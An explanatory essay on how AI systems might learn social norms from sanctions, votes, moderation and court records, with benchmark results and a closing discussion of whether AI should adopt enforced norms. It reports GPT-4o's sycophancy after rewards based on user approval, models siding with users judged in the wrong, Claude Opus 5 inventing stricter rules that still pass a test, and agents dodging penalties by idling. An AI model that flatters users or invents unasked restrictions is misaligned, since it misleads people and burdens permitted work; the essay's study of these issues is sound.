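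Silly rules reduced this danger because they added interactions in which members could watch bystanders without risking anything. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction. When members had weak starting beliefs and 60% of them were punishers, about three quarters of the groups with this many silly rules survived to the 250th time step, with an average of 50 members. Even the groups that survived with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

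These benefits depend on punishers losing little when they signal that they will punish, since they signal even when the rule is silly. Suppose each signal takes 0.02 points from the punisher and 19 out of 20 interactions involve silly rules. A punisher then loses 0.4 points for every important interaction, while a victim in a group with 60% punishers can expect to gain only 0.2 points from that interaction. In simulations where each signal took 0.02 points and members already had reliable estimates, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their members.

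When people punish someone for breaking a silly rule, a value learner gets good evidence that enforcement works but poor evidence of what people most need to protect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that does not distinguish silly rules from other rules will expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as rules against speeding. It will also treat every enforced rule as equally important when it cannot follow them all. A moderation system that is short of time, for example, should delete a dangerous recipe for bottled beans before it corrects any full stops. A list of punishments does not show which rules are silly, so the learner also needs to know how each act affects other people. The simulation did not test whether agents could learn which rules were silly, because its agents knew this from the start.

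### Agents that learn from a public record

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that had to learn what their group punished. In one of their games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more common it is, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents earn double for eating red berries, and the other half earn double for green. Every agent also does better by eating while others plant.

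Agents can zap one another with a beam that temporarily freezes the target. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired, and shares this record with all agents. Zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping as approval. Unlike a log of deleted comments, the record therefore includes acts that went unpunished.

Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a zap is in a given situation. The agent then receives a bonus for zapping when the estimate is at least 50% and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it is below 50%. Groups with this classifier coordinated better on one colour and earned more than groups without it.

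Some groups settled on planting blue, although every agent would have earned more if the group had settled on red or green. Early in training, agents zap each other more or less at random. If they happen to spare those planting blue, the classifier learns the pattern and the bonus reinforces it. The record of such a group would show consistent enforcement of a norm that no member had a reason to prefer.

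The agents also zapped one another to compete for berries, so some of the zaps recorded as disapproval were selfish attacks. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first "norm" the classifier learned may have been simply to zap anyone who might take a nearby berry.

In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout, and the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible explanation is that once agents stopped misbehaving, the record contained no new examples of misbehaviour, so the classifier stopped classifying it as disapproved of and the behaviour returned. The researchers could not confirm this. They responded by freezing the classifier early in training, but a frozen classifier cannot adapt if the norm later changes. They also tried agents that learned only from the zaps they witnessed themselves. These did better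 than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with access to the public record.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents learned by trial and error to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed, which made the cause hard to identify. They learned faster when others punished anyone who ate it, because the punishment was immediate. Adding a silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, improved the group's results further. Köster and colleagues explain that such rules can help agents learn how to enforce and comply with norms in general. However, a learner that saw only this group's punishments could not tell which berry was poisonous.

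### Inferring norms without sanctions

A norm that everybody obeys leads to few punishments, so a learner might do better to watch how people behave. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tried this in a simulated orchard. Three experienced agents followed norms such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and nobody punished anyone. A newcomer started by giving each of 68 possible norms a low probability. It assumed that the others wanted apples and pursued them sensibly within a shared set of norms. Walking past ripe apples on a neighbour's land would be odd unless a norm forbade taking them, so when an agent did this, the newcomer used Bayes' rule to raise the probability of that norm.

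When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer had accepted 83% of them after 300 steps. A norm counted as accepted once its probability reached 95%. But only 32% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real, so it had accepted about four real norms and about nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed one norm, only 6% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real.

Some of the false norms came from coincidence. One agent cleaned the river regularly, so the water never became very dirty. The newcomer therefore never saw anyone move when the river was very dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden whenever the river was more than 55% dirty. Other errors were less serious, because the list contained overlapping rules, such as versions of the same rule with different thresholds for dirt. The newcomer also missed the real norm that farmers should pay the cleaner,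 probably because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the orchard and often failed to pay.

Sanctions could have corrected the mistake about payment, since a farmer punished for not paying must have had a duty to pay. Oldenburg and Tan note that their framework could include sanctions, though these experiments did not. They also tested groups of only newcomers. These agents tried out possible norms, took one another's obedience as evidence that those norms existed, and converged on shared norms, many of them silly, that none of the agents had believed in at the start.

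The newcomer learned the norms in hundreds of steps, while agents like those of Vinitsky and colleagues need millions. But the researchers had given the newcomer an accurate account of how the others planned and a list of candidate norms, which a language model has to come up with itself.

### A newcomer in an unfamiliar café

Language models can often guess a familiar norm from their training text about human life, without observing anything. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested them on 50 arbitrary norms. Some restrict where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave by the left door. Others allow movement only on even-numbered turns, require a queue that zigzags away from the counter, or assign exits by shirt colour.

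A language model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has to reach two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Agents can always break the community's hidden norm, but a red X immediately marks the offender for one step. Each violation deducts 20 points, and each goal adds 10. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community, where at least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At each step, the model writes down its best guess at the norm.

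The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the newcomer in new episodes, half in the café and half in another setting, such as a library or a bank. They arrange these episodes so that the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. An episode is a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new setting |
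|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models had little trouble with the errands themselves. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café. Their main difficulty was working out the norms, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually obeyed a norm once it knew what it was. The human figure is higher than an average person would achieve, because Li and colleagues counted only the best result for each norm to check that the norms were learnable. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. The developers of the three leading models in the table have since released stronger ones, so these scores are not an upper limit on what AI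 can do.

In NormGym, a red X publicly and immediately marks every violation and never an innocent move, whereas police and court records miss most offences and include some false ones. Nobody in the café spares a friend, takes revenge or punishes for show, and the norm never changes. Even with this ideal record to learn from, the best model failed in nearly half of the episodes.

A false guess about a norm is far easier to reject when enforcement is perfect. If every violation brings a red X, a single unpunished move shows that the move is allowed. In Cologne, only about 15% of passengers confronted the woman who dropped litter. If sanctions were that rare, an observer would have to see 19 unpunished moves in a row before the chance of such a run under a real norm fell below 5%.

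NormGym measures how well a model learns norms it could not have guessed. In one respect this makes the test harder than real life, because the models' knowledge of ordinary cafés is of little use. A care robot, by contrast, could guess many of a care home's norms before it arrived.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

Li and colleagues also tracked how the models' guesses changed. The guesses of the stronger models improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models went on breaking norms and seeing red Xs. They improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after another agent moved without being sanctioned. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. (GPT-5.6 Sol rated the accuracy of the guesses, and people who checked 300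 of its ratings agreed with about 70% of them.)

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this guess while other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction, and dropped it only after one of its own moves received a red X. Any one of the unsanctioned moves was enough to refute the guess. Even if the community had punished only 15% of violations, the chance that all 173 would go unpunished would have been less than one in a trillion.

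The design of the test may explain part of this weakness. According to the paper's appendix, the text prompt includes a notice when the newcomer is sanctioned, and the model's memory records these sanctions. Other agents' violations appear as marks in a picture. A model that reads text more reliably than pictures would learn more from its own mistakes than from those of others for that reason alone.

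The models also invented norms, much as Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer did. Claude Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, of which 43% had no basis in the real norm or the instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, then added an exit route and several forbidden areas. An invented rule lowers the joint success score only if it stops the newcomer from finishing or leads it to break the real norm, so a model can pass the test with rules much stricter than the community's.

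Li and colleagues trained agents purely by trial and error, with a separate agent for each norm, for a million steps, using two kinds of neural network. Joint success in the café was 8% for one kind and 13% for the other. In about a fifth of the test episodes, these agents avoided punishment in another way, by doing nothing but waiting.

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and kept the other 17 for testing. Before this training, the model had no joint successes. Training it to pick the norm from a list raised joint success to 3.9%, and training it to choose permitted moves raised it to 2.0%. Training it to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm made no difference on its own, but combining this with training on choosing moves raised joint success to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 episodes.

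The model learned the exercises much better than it learned to find norms. With training on judgement alone, for example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53% to 80%, but in the full test it still barely revised its guesses after watching others. Larger models might benefit more from this training, but the researchers did not try it on any.

### Copying habits along with the norm

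*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses sanctions that reveal much less. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two share a norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "drendal" instead of "and". The third, a newcomer, answers better when it can read the others' reasoning. If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the others reply only "No response", so it has to work out what was wrong.

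The newcomer was usually Gemma-3 4B, a small model. It rarely followed the norm when it had only a memory of its last ten discussions, and Claude Sonnet did little better as the newcomer. Wynn and colleagues then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. The most successful version simply made each message resemble the others', and it followed the norm about 61% of the time. Results varied widely across the 48 norms. Norms that required an exact number of repetitions were especially hard, but a model may understand that it should write "true" exactly twice and still lose count.

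The researchers next gave the two established members personal habits that nobody enforced, such as always adding a star or using the made-up word "velmish". The versions that followed the norm best also copied these habits most, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one discussion the norm required only the lightning bolt, but the editing model described it as also requiring stars, "velmish" and the word "side".

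Copying everything is reasonable if it has no downside, since it gets the newcomer into the discussion. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Human preschoolers copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, but the models did not become more selective. Their accuracy and their compliance with the norm both fell steeply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, the best of the editing models.

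The records that the editing models received explain some of this copying. Two of the four versions saw only messages from established members, none of which had been refused, so they had no sanctions to learn from. The other two could also examine the newcomer's rejected messages, and they copied somewhat less. But if every accepted message has both the star and the lightning bolt, and every rejected message has neither, the norm could require just the star or just the lightning bolt. Telling these norms apart requires a message with only one of the two.

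Li and colleagues found much less confusion of this kind. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already learned perfectly, but gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door. In one of those cases, it interpreted the pauses as agents queueing or giving way to one another.

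This does not contradict the results of Wynn and colleagues, because the two tests used different models, sanctions and measures. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Gemma-3 4B, and Li and colleagues chose norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered. A red X marks a single move, while "No response" rejects a whole message. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, but a newcomer in NormGym could pause after every step and still score a joint success. Finding out how much of the difference comes from the models would require running the same models through both tests.

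A newcomer could separate norms from habits by dropping one behaviour at a time and waiting for a reaction. A robot that did this in a care home would have to break real norms to learn which ones mattered, and some of those norms might protect residents. It would be safer to learn from others' mistakes, as the Awá's ethnographers did from the man with the bright feathers. However, the models in NormGym made little use of such evidence.

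## AI models trained on votes, moderation decisions and court rulings

The researchers who built NormGym invented its norms, so they knew the right answer to every test. Developers who train AI models on real records don't have known right answers to check against, but they use the records anyway, mainly because millions are free.

### Votes and reverted edits

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) wanted to improve preference models, which score a text by how much people would like it. Developers use these scores as rewards when they train a chatbot. Paying people to compare texts is expensive, so the researchers first trained their models on public signs of approval and disapproval, and then on a small set of comparisons made for the purpose.

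| Source | Which text counted as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | The answer with more upvotes, with a bonus if the questioner accepted it | 5.8 million |
| Reddit, a large collection of forums | The comment with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | The page after an editor reversed suspected vandalism | 1.4 million |

The researchers scored each Stack Exchange answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added 1 if the questioner had accepted it. The logarithm makes the first few votes count for much more than later ones. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scored 4, the same as an unaccepted one with 15. The researchers did not pair answers with equal scores.

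This extra stage helped the larger models learn new tasks from fewer purpose-made comparisons. The tasks included choosing the better of two summaries and judging whether an action was morally acceptable. The models benefited more when the researchers taught them to label the higher-ranked text "good" and the lower-ranked text "bad", which conveys less information than teaching them that one ranked above the other. With 500 purpose-made comparisons, this raised accuracy by about 5% on average. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned one community's detailed ranking has to unlearn it when a new task requires a different one. If so, the models gained a rough sense of good and bad text from the votes, but the communities' finer priorities made new tasks harder to learn.

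Training on preferences alone often worked worse than skipping preference training altogether. Preference training helped consistently only when the models also learned to imitate the better text. The researchers suspect that models trained on preferences alone picked up trivial features, such as length. Votes are prone to this problem because an upvote can reward a correct answer, a joke or the first reply people saw. A reversed edit on Wikipedia is closer to a sanction, since an editor has objected to a particular change and given a reason.

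The researchers also used only the forums they thought had the best data. They left out r/AmItheAsshole because it overlapped with one of their tests of moral judgement.

### Verdicts on who was at fault

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 of these stories and 626,714 verdicts for *Scruples*. In one story, a man shuts the door on a salesperson after saying "Sorry, not interested", and all seven voters blame the salesperson. In a sample of the data, voters blamed the other person in 54.4% of verdicts, the author in 29.8%, nobody in 8.9% and everybody in 4.8%. In the rest, they asked for more information.

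Many stories divided the voters, so Lourie and colleagues had models predict how the votes would split. When a typical model gives the story's author a 50% chance of blame, that could mean either that voters will split evenly or that they will probably agree but the model can't predict which way. The researchers changed the form of the prediction to separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

The language models of 2020 did poorly on the full stories but considerably better at comparing two briefly described actions, such as asking a family to keep a toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Lourie and colleagues concluded that the models struggled more with complicated stories than with basic ethical judgements. Models are now far better at reading comprehension, so complicated stories are probably less of an obstacle.

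The verdicts have limits however well a model reads the stories. At least half of the stories had eight verdicts or fewer, and eight voters drawn from an evenly divided community would split 6 to 2 or more unequally 29% of the time. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reduces this problem by using posts with at least 50 verdicts, but later voters can read earlier verdicts, so even these may not be independent. The voters also hear only the accused person's side of the story.

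*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Some of the situations came from Reddit, but paid crowdworkers supplied the judgements, so the data resemble an opinion survey more than a record of rewards and punishments. People who checked Delphi's answers to new questions accepted more than 90% of them.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that even a very accurate model of this kind can only mimic the population that supplied its data. If Delphi answered every question as those crowdworkers would, it would be a cheap and useful poll of them, but it would not have the general sense of ethics suggested by its name, which is borrowed from the Greek oracle.

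### Norms recovered from deleted comments

Moderators' decisions have consequences that survey answers lack. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues saved Reddit comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They discarded more than a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often delete a whole conversation along with the comment that started it. This left 2.8 million removals from 100 large communities over ten months.

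For each community, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish removed comments from comments that moderators left up. The classifiers averaged 71.4% on a measure where guessing would score about 50%. Each classifier then predicted whether its community would have removed each of the 2.8 million comments. Three people read samples of the comments that many classifiers predicted would be removed, and named the norm that each group of comments seemed to break.

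The study found eight norms that applied almost everywhere, including norms against racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs and personal attacks. Another 21 applied in some groups of communities, and 15 only in single communities. Moderators of a science forum, for instance, removed explanations based on half-remembered high-school lessons. Some communities removed comments that contained only a thank-you.

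Chandrasekharan and colleagues write that their findings show what Reddit values, but removals are evidence of what its moderators enforce. One of the eight nearly universal norms was a ban on abusing or criticising moderators, while hostility to Muslims and immigrants appeared as a separate offence in only one group of three communities. A likely reason is that moderators can delete comments and use that power to punish offences against themselves. Some attacks on Muslims may also have fallen under the wider norm against racist abuse. A model that equated enforcement with values might instead infer that Reddit's users care more about moderators' feelings than about religious minorities.

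The researchers partly guessed the norms, because they did not know why any particular comment had been removed. The three readers could not identify a norm in 32 of the 100 groups of comments they examined. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes a public dataset of more than two million removed comments, which also lacks the reasons for removal. Its creators labelled about 40,000 of the comments by the norm they appeared to break, so a model trained on those labels learns the creators' interpretation of the moderators' decisions.

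Moderators also miss most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used classifiers to find comments that might break the eight widespread norms, and crowdworkers to check a sample. It estimated that moderators removed about one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020.

A model that only has to recognise violations can still learn from records in which moderators left most violations up. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 comments break a norm and moderators remove 3 of them. The remaining 997 comments include 57 violations, but 94% of the 997 break no norm, so the model can learn how the two groups differ. The missed violations do more damage if the removed comments are unusual. If moderators mostly act on reports, for example, the model will learn which insults people report, and may treat the others as acceptable.

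### Likes, shares and outrage

Likes and shares are rewards, and people adjust what they write to get them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter (now X) users. They trained a classifier to detect moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged posts received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3% more outrage the next day.

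That is a small effect, and the data alone could not show that the likes caused it, so the researchers ran two experiments with 240 people in total. In the first, participants chose one of two political posts to publish in each of 30 rounds, and outraged posts earned more likes on average. Participants, including those who had first seen a feed of calm posts, chose outrage more often as the rounds went on. They had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, so the experiment shows that people can learn to post outrage for approval but does not measure how often they do so in ordinary life.

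Participants who had first seen a mostly outraged feed tended to choose an outraged post in the first round, before they had received any likes. On Twitter, users whose networks were more politically extreme also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers allowed for the users' own politics. A model that counted each outraged post as a separate vote against some behaviour would therefore overcount, because some of the people posting were copying those around them.

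Readers overestimate outrage as well. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked people who had just posted on Twitter how outraged they felt, and asked others to judge this from the posts. The readers inferred more outrage than the posters reported. Participants who saw feeds full of posts whose outrage readers had overestimated thought the whole network was more outraged and considered outrage more socially appropriate. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some of the data, but the results held after he corrected it.

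If people hired to label posts for training make the same mistake as these readers, the model will learn to overestimate the writers' anger and may infer stricter norms than the community holds. Asking the writers would be better, although they may understate their anger when they talk to a researcher.

The platform also influences which posts users see and can therefore like. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025) compared Twitter users' ratings of posts from two versions of their own feed, one ranked by Twitter's algorithm to attract engagement and one ordered chronologically. The ranked feed contained more angry and hostile political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Like counts therefore reflect the algorithm's choices as well as users' tastes.

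### Describing a fact and judging a breach

Developers often avoid messy records by asking people to label facts instead. To enforce a rule against obscene language, for instance, they might train a model to detect it and then delete whatever the model flags. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this approach produces harsher judgments than those of the people the model is supposed to imitate.

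Researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments. One group of crowdworkers said which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. Another group read the code and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each group judged every item.

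On average, the first method produced more violations than the second, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments, although logically the two should give the same answer. Suppose that 12 of 20 people call a dog large, but only 9 of 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs. A system that follows the majority would evict the dog if it used the first set of answers and let it stay if it used the second.

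The researchers ruled out several explanations for the gap. It remained when they told the first group what the judgements were about, for example that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. Neither the wording of the question (breaking the code or complying with it) nor the order in which people gave their verdict and listed the features made a significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a mistake could harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only results in a wrong description.

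Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts and more likely to flag violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as if the researchers had corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels or thrown away at least half of the data.

This is an argument for using records of sanctions, because a moderator's deletion or a court's verdict is already a judgement that someone broke a rule, so it includes whatever benefit of the doubt the moderator or judge gave. But the crowdworkers' verdicts affected nobody, and all the codes were fictional. Real moderators who face an angry user or a queue of thousands of comments may be more lenient or harsher than these participants.

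### When users' approval becomes the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

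During this kind of training, a model writes answers, several signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Training can therefore reward flattery even if nobody wants it, because users approve of it slightly too often and their approval has slightly too much weight.

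OpenAI's early assessment is that something similar happened. It believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings, and other changes, including one to the model's memory of users, may have contributed.

The same kind of approval also misled OpenAI when it checked the update. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The company began to withdraw it within days.

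Users who rate an AI model's answers about their own conflicts have a stake in being told they were right, whereas people who vote on r/AmItheAsshole posts are third parties who gain nothing by excusing the poster. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 AI models on posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's behaviour in about half of the cases. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more.

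When the models disagreed with Reddit's verdicts, they mostly sided with the user. One would expect this if training had rewarded the approval of the person asking, although Reddit's verdicts are not the moral truth and a tactful adviser might also avoid telling someone that they behaved badly. The newest models may behave differently.

Third-party votes would not settle whose approval should count. OpenAI noted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality could not suit all of them. A reward that averages their ratings hides the kind of disagreement that Lourie and colleagues tried to preserve.

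### Learning from court rulings

Courts address two of these weaknesses, since a judge hears both sides and usually gives reasons. Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, proposes teaching AI systems what people want using the data that legal systems produce, such as statutes, contracts and judges' interpretations of them. Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, he starts from the fact that nobody can write rules for every situation. Lawyers have long dealt with this by using broad standards, such as "reasonable care", and working out their meaning case by case. Nay is less interested in law as a threat of punishment than as a statement of what a society values. He concedes that law partly reflects who held political power when it was made, but considers it the most legitimate source available for learning those values.

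Reasons can show a learner which features of a case mattered. A single ruling that stars were irrelevant would have helped the models in Wynn and colleagues' tests separate the norm from the habit. A good judgment may also explain why an earlier case that looked similar was decided differently, which a log of deletions never does.

The stated reasons for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that justices of the US Supreme Court vote first, and one of them then writes the opinion to justify the result. Officials who decide on tax deductions or safety violations often give no reasons unless someone challenges them. A justification written afterwards is still useful for learning the rule, because later courts will rely on it, but it is weaker evidence of why the judges decided as they did.

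Published rulings can also make prediction look easier than it is. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, 2016) describes a model, trained on 584 cases, that correctly predicted whether the court had found a violation in 79% of them. But the model read the court's own account of the facts, taken from the published judgments. A court that has reached a decision may emphasise the facts that support it, so the model may have picked up hints of the outcome that nobody would have before a trial.

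A more basic objection is that the disputes that reach a verdict are unlike the rest. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose that a customer who slipped on a wet floor sues a shop for an amount *J*. The customer's lawyer puts the chance of winning at *P*₁, the shop's lawyer puts it at *P*₂, and a trial would cost the two sides *C* more than a settlement. If both sides care only about money, they will go to trial only when

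(*P*₁ − *P*₂) × *J* > *C*.

Let *J* be $100,000 and *C* be $30,000. If the shop ignored the spill for five hours, both lawyers might give the customer a 95% chance. They agree, so the left side is zero and the case settles. If the spill had been there for twenty minutes, the customer's lawyer might say 70% and the shop's lawyer 35%. The left side is then $35,000, and the case goes to trial.

Trials therefore tend to involve conduct close to the line between lawful and unlawful. If both sides have equal amounts at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, Priest and Klein's model implies that plaintiffs will win about half of the trials, wherever the line is. If judges became much stricter with shops, lawyers would notice and settle the newly clear cases. The share of trials that customers win would then drift back towards half, and an AI model that learned from counts of verdicts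 could miss the change entirely.

Actual win rates often differ from half. American patients who take doctors to trial for malpractice win only about a quarter of the time, possibly because doctors want to protect their reputations and so settle the cases they expect to lose. This low rate is also a result of selection, so it doesn't show that American law tolerates most medical carelessness.

Selection does less harm to a model trained on the facts of cases as well as their outcomes. From enough trials about spills, such a model could infer that liability begins at around twenty minutes, and hard cases are the best evidence of that threshold. It would still see few examples of plainly unacceptable conduct, and might misjudge conduct unlike anything in the reports. Nay's proposal partly allows for this by including statutes, which state many of the obvious prohibitions that litigants seldom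 dispute.

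## Whether an AI should adopt the norms a society enforces

Even if a learner knew exactly which norms a society enforces and which of them its members endorse, someone would still have to decide what an AI system should do with that knowledge. The main answers agree about most everyday norms, so it helps to test them on a norm that a government enforced and almost everyone now condemns.

### The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850

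The US Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act as part of a compromise between the slave states of the South and the free states of the North. Anyone who hid or rescued a person escaping slavery faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. Federal officers could order bystanders to help with a capture. The accused could not testify before the commissioner who decided their case, and the commissioner received $10 for sending them into slavery but only $5 for letting them go.

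Many northerners defied the law. In 1858, a crowd from Oberlin and Wellington, Ohio, freed John Price, who had escaped from slavery in Kentucky, from captors holding him in a hotel. A federal grand jury indicted 37 of the rescuers, while a grand jury in their own county indicted four of the captors for kidnapping. Federal juries convicted two rescuers before the two sides agreed to drop the remaining charges. Congress repealed the Act in 1864.

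A learner that read only the federal files would infer that helping someone escape slavery was a serious offence. It would be right about the federal norm, and it could not dismiss the convictions as false enforcement, because many white southerners sincerely supported that norm. It would infer the opposite norm from the county's files on the same event.

The evidence should also include resistance to rules. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that even a formal law works only if officials and ordinary people go along with it. A jury that refuses to convict or a family that hides a fugitive therefore reveals something about a community's norms, just as a conviction does. Escapes from slavery are evidence too, since the people who fled rejected the rule at great risk to themselves,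 although court files seldom recorded their reasons.

Resistance to an enforced norm shows only that people disagree about it. In 1957, a white crowd in Little Rock, Arkansas, tried to keep Black students out of a high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. An AI that always adopted the values of people who resist enforcement would have adopted that crowd's values.

### Joining the existing order

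In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with Hadfield, she says that human values "are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", meaning the stable pattern that results when members of a group respond to what the others accept and punish. A newcomer to a community could work out that pattern by watching, and she wants AI systems to be able to do the same. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) rejects the idea that developers should extract values from people's heads and install them in a machine.

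On this view, an AI should follow a group's arbitrary rules as well as its useful ones. Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues note that groups often exclude people who break arbitrary rules, and that these rules change too quickly for training data to keep up. An outsider may also misjudge which rules are arbitrary. In a September 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?*, Hadfield observed that wearing a mask outdoors would have broken a norm a year earlier but had since become important. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that large numbers of agents that don't recognize norms could erode the informal expectations that hold a society together.

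Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell distinguish normative competence, which lets an agent avoid sanctions, from normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's rules even when nobody would punish a breach. They measure compliance by "sanction regret", which is roughly

sanctionable acts the agent commits − sanctionable acts it would commit if it followed the community's equilibrium.

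Suppose an AI managing an Ohio farmhouse in 1858 hid five people escaping slavery, and nobody found out. It would count as competent because it avoided every sanction. Its regret would be five if federal law defined what was sanctionable, but zero if the norms of Oberlin did. Training it to reduce its regret under federal law would teach it to turn such people away. The measure only works once someone has decided which institution has the authority to classify acts as sanctionable.

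They also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for instance by refusing to do business with firms that flout the law. Otherwise, as AI agents replace human trading partners, people would have less reason to behave well. In the 1850s, however, an AI shopkeeper following this rule could have refused to sell food to a family that sheltered fugitives.

An audience member at Hadfield's talk raised a more serious worry. Institutions currently have to act through people, who can refuse or rebel if an institution becomes harmful, and AI agents could remove that restraint. Enforcement of the Fugitive Slave Act depended on marshals, jurors and bystanders, many of whom would not cooperate. With obedient AI marshals, the government would have needed the cooperation of far fewer people.

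Hadfield replied that aligning AI agents with human institutions does not require giving them a place in those institutions. She wants panels of ordinary citizens to help judge what behaviour is acceptable. In their essay, she, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call citizens' refusal to go along with unlawful decrees an important defence of democracy. They also write that an AI agent should be able to distinguish a deliberate breach meant to contest a norm from an accidental one. But a defence against unlawful decrees would not have covered the Fugitive Slave Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1859 that the Act was constitutional.

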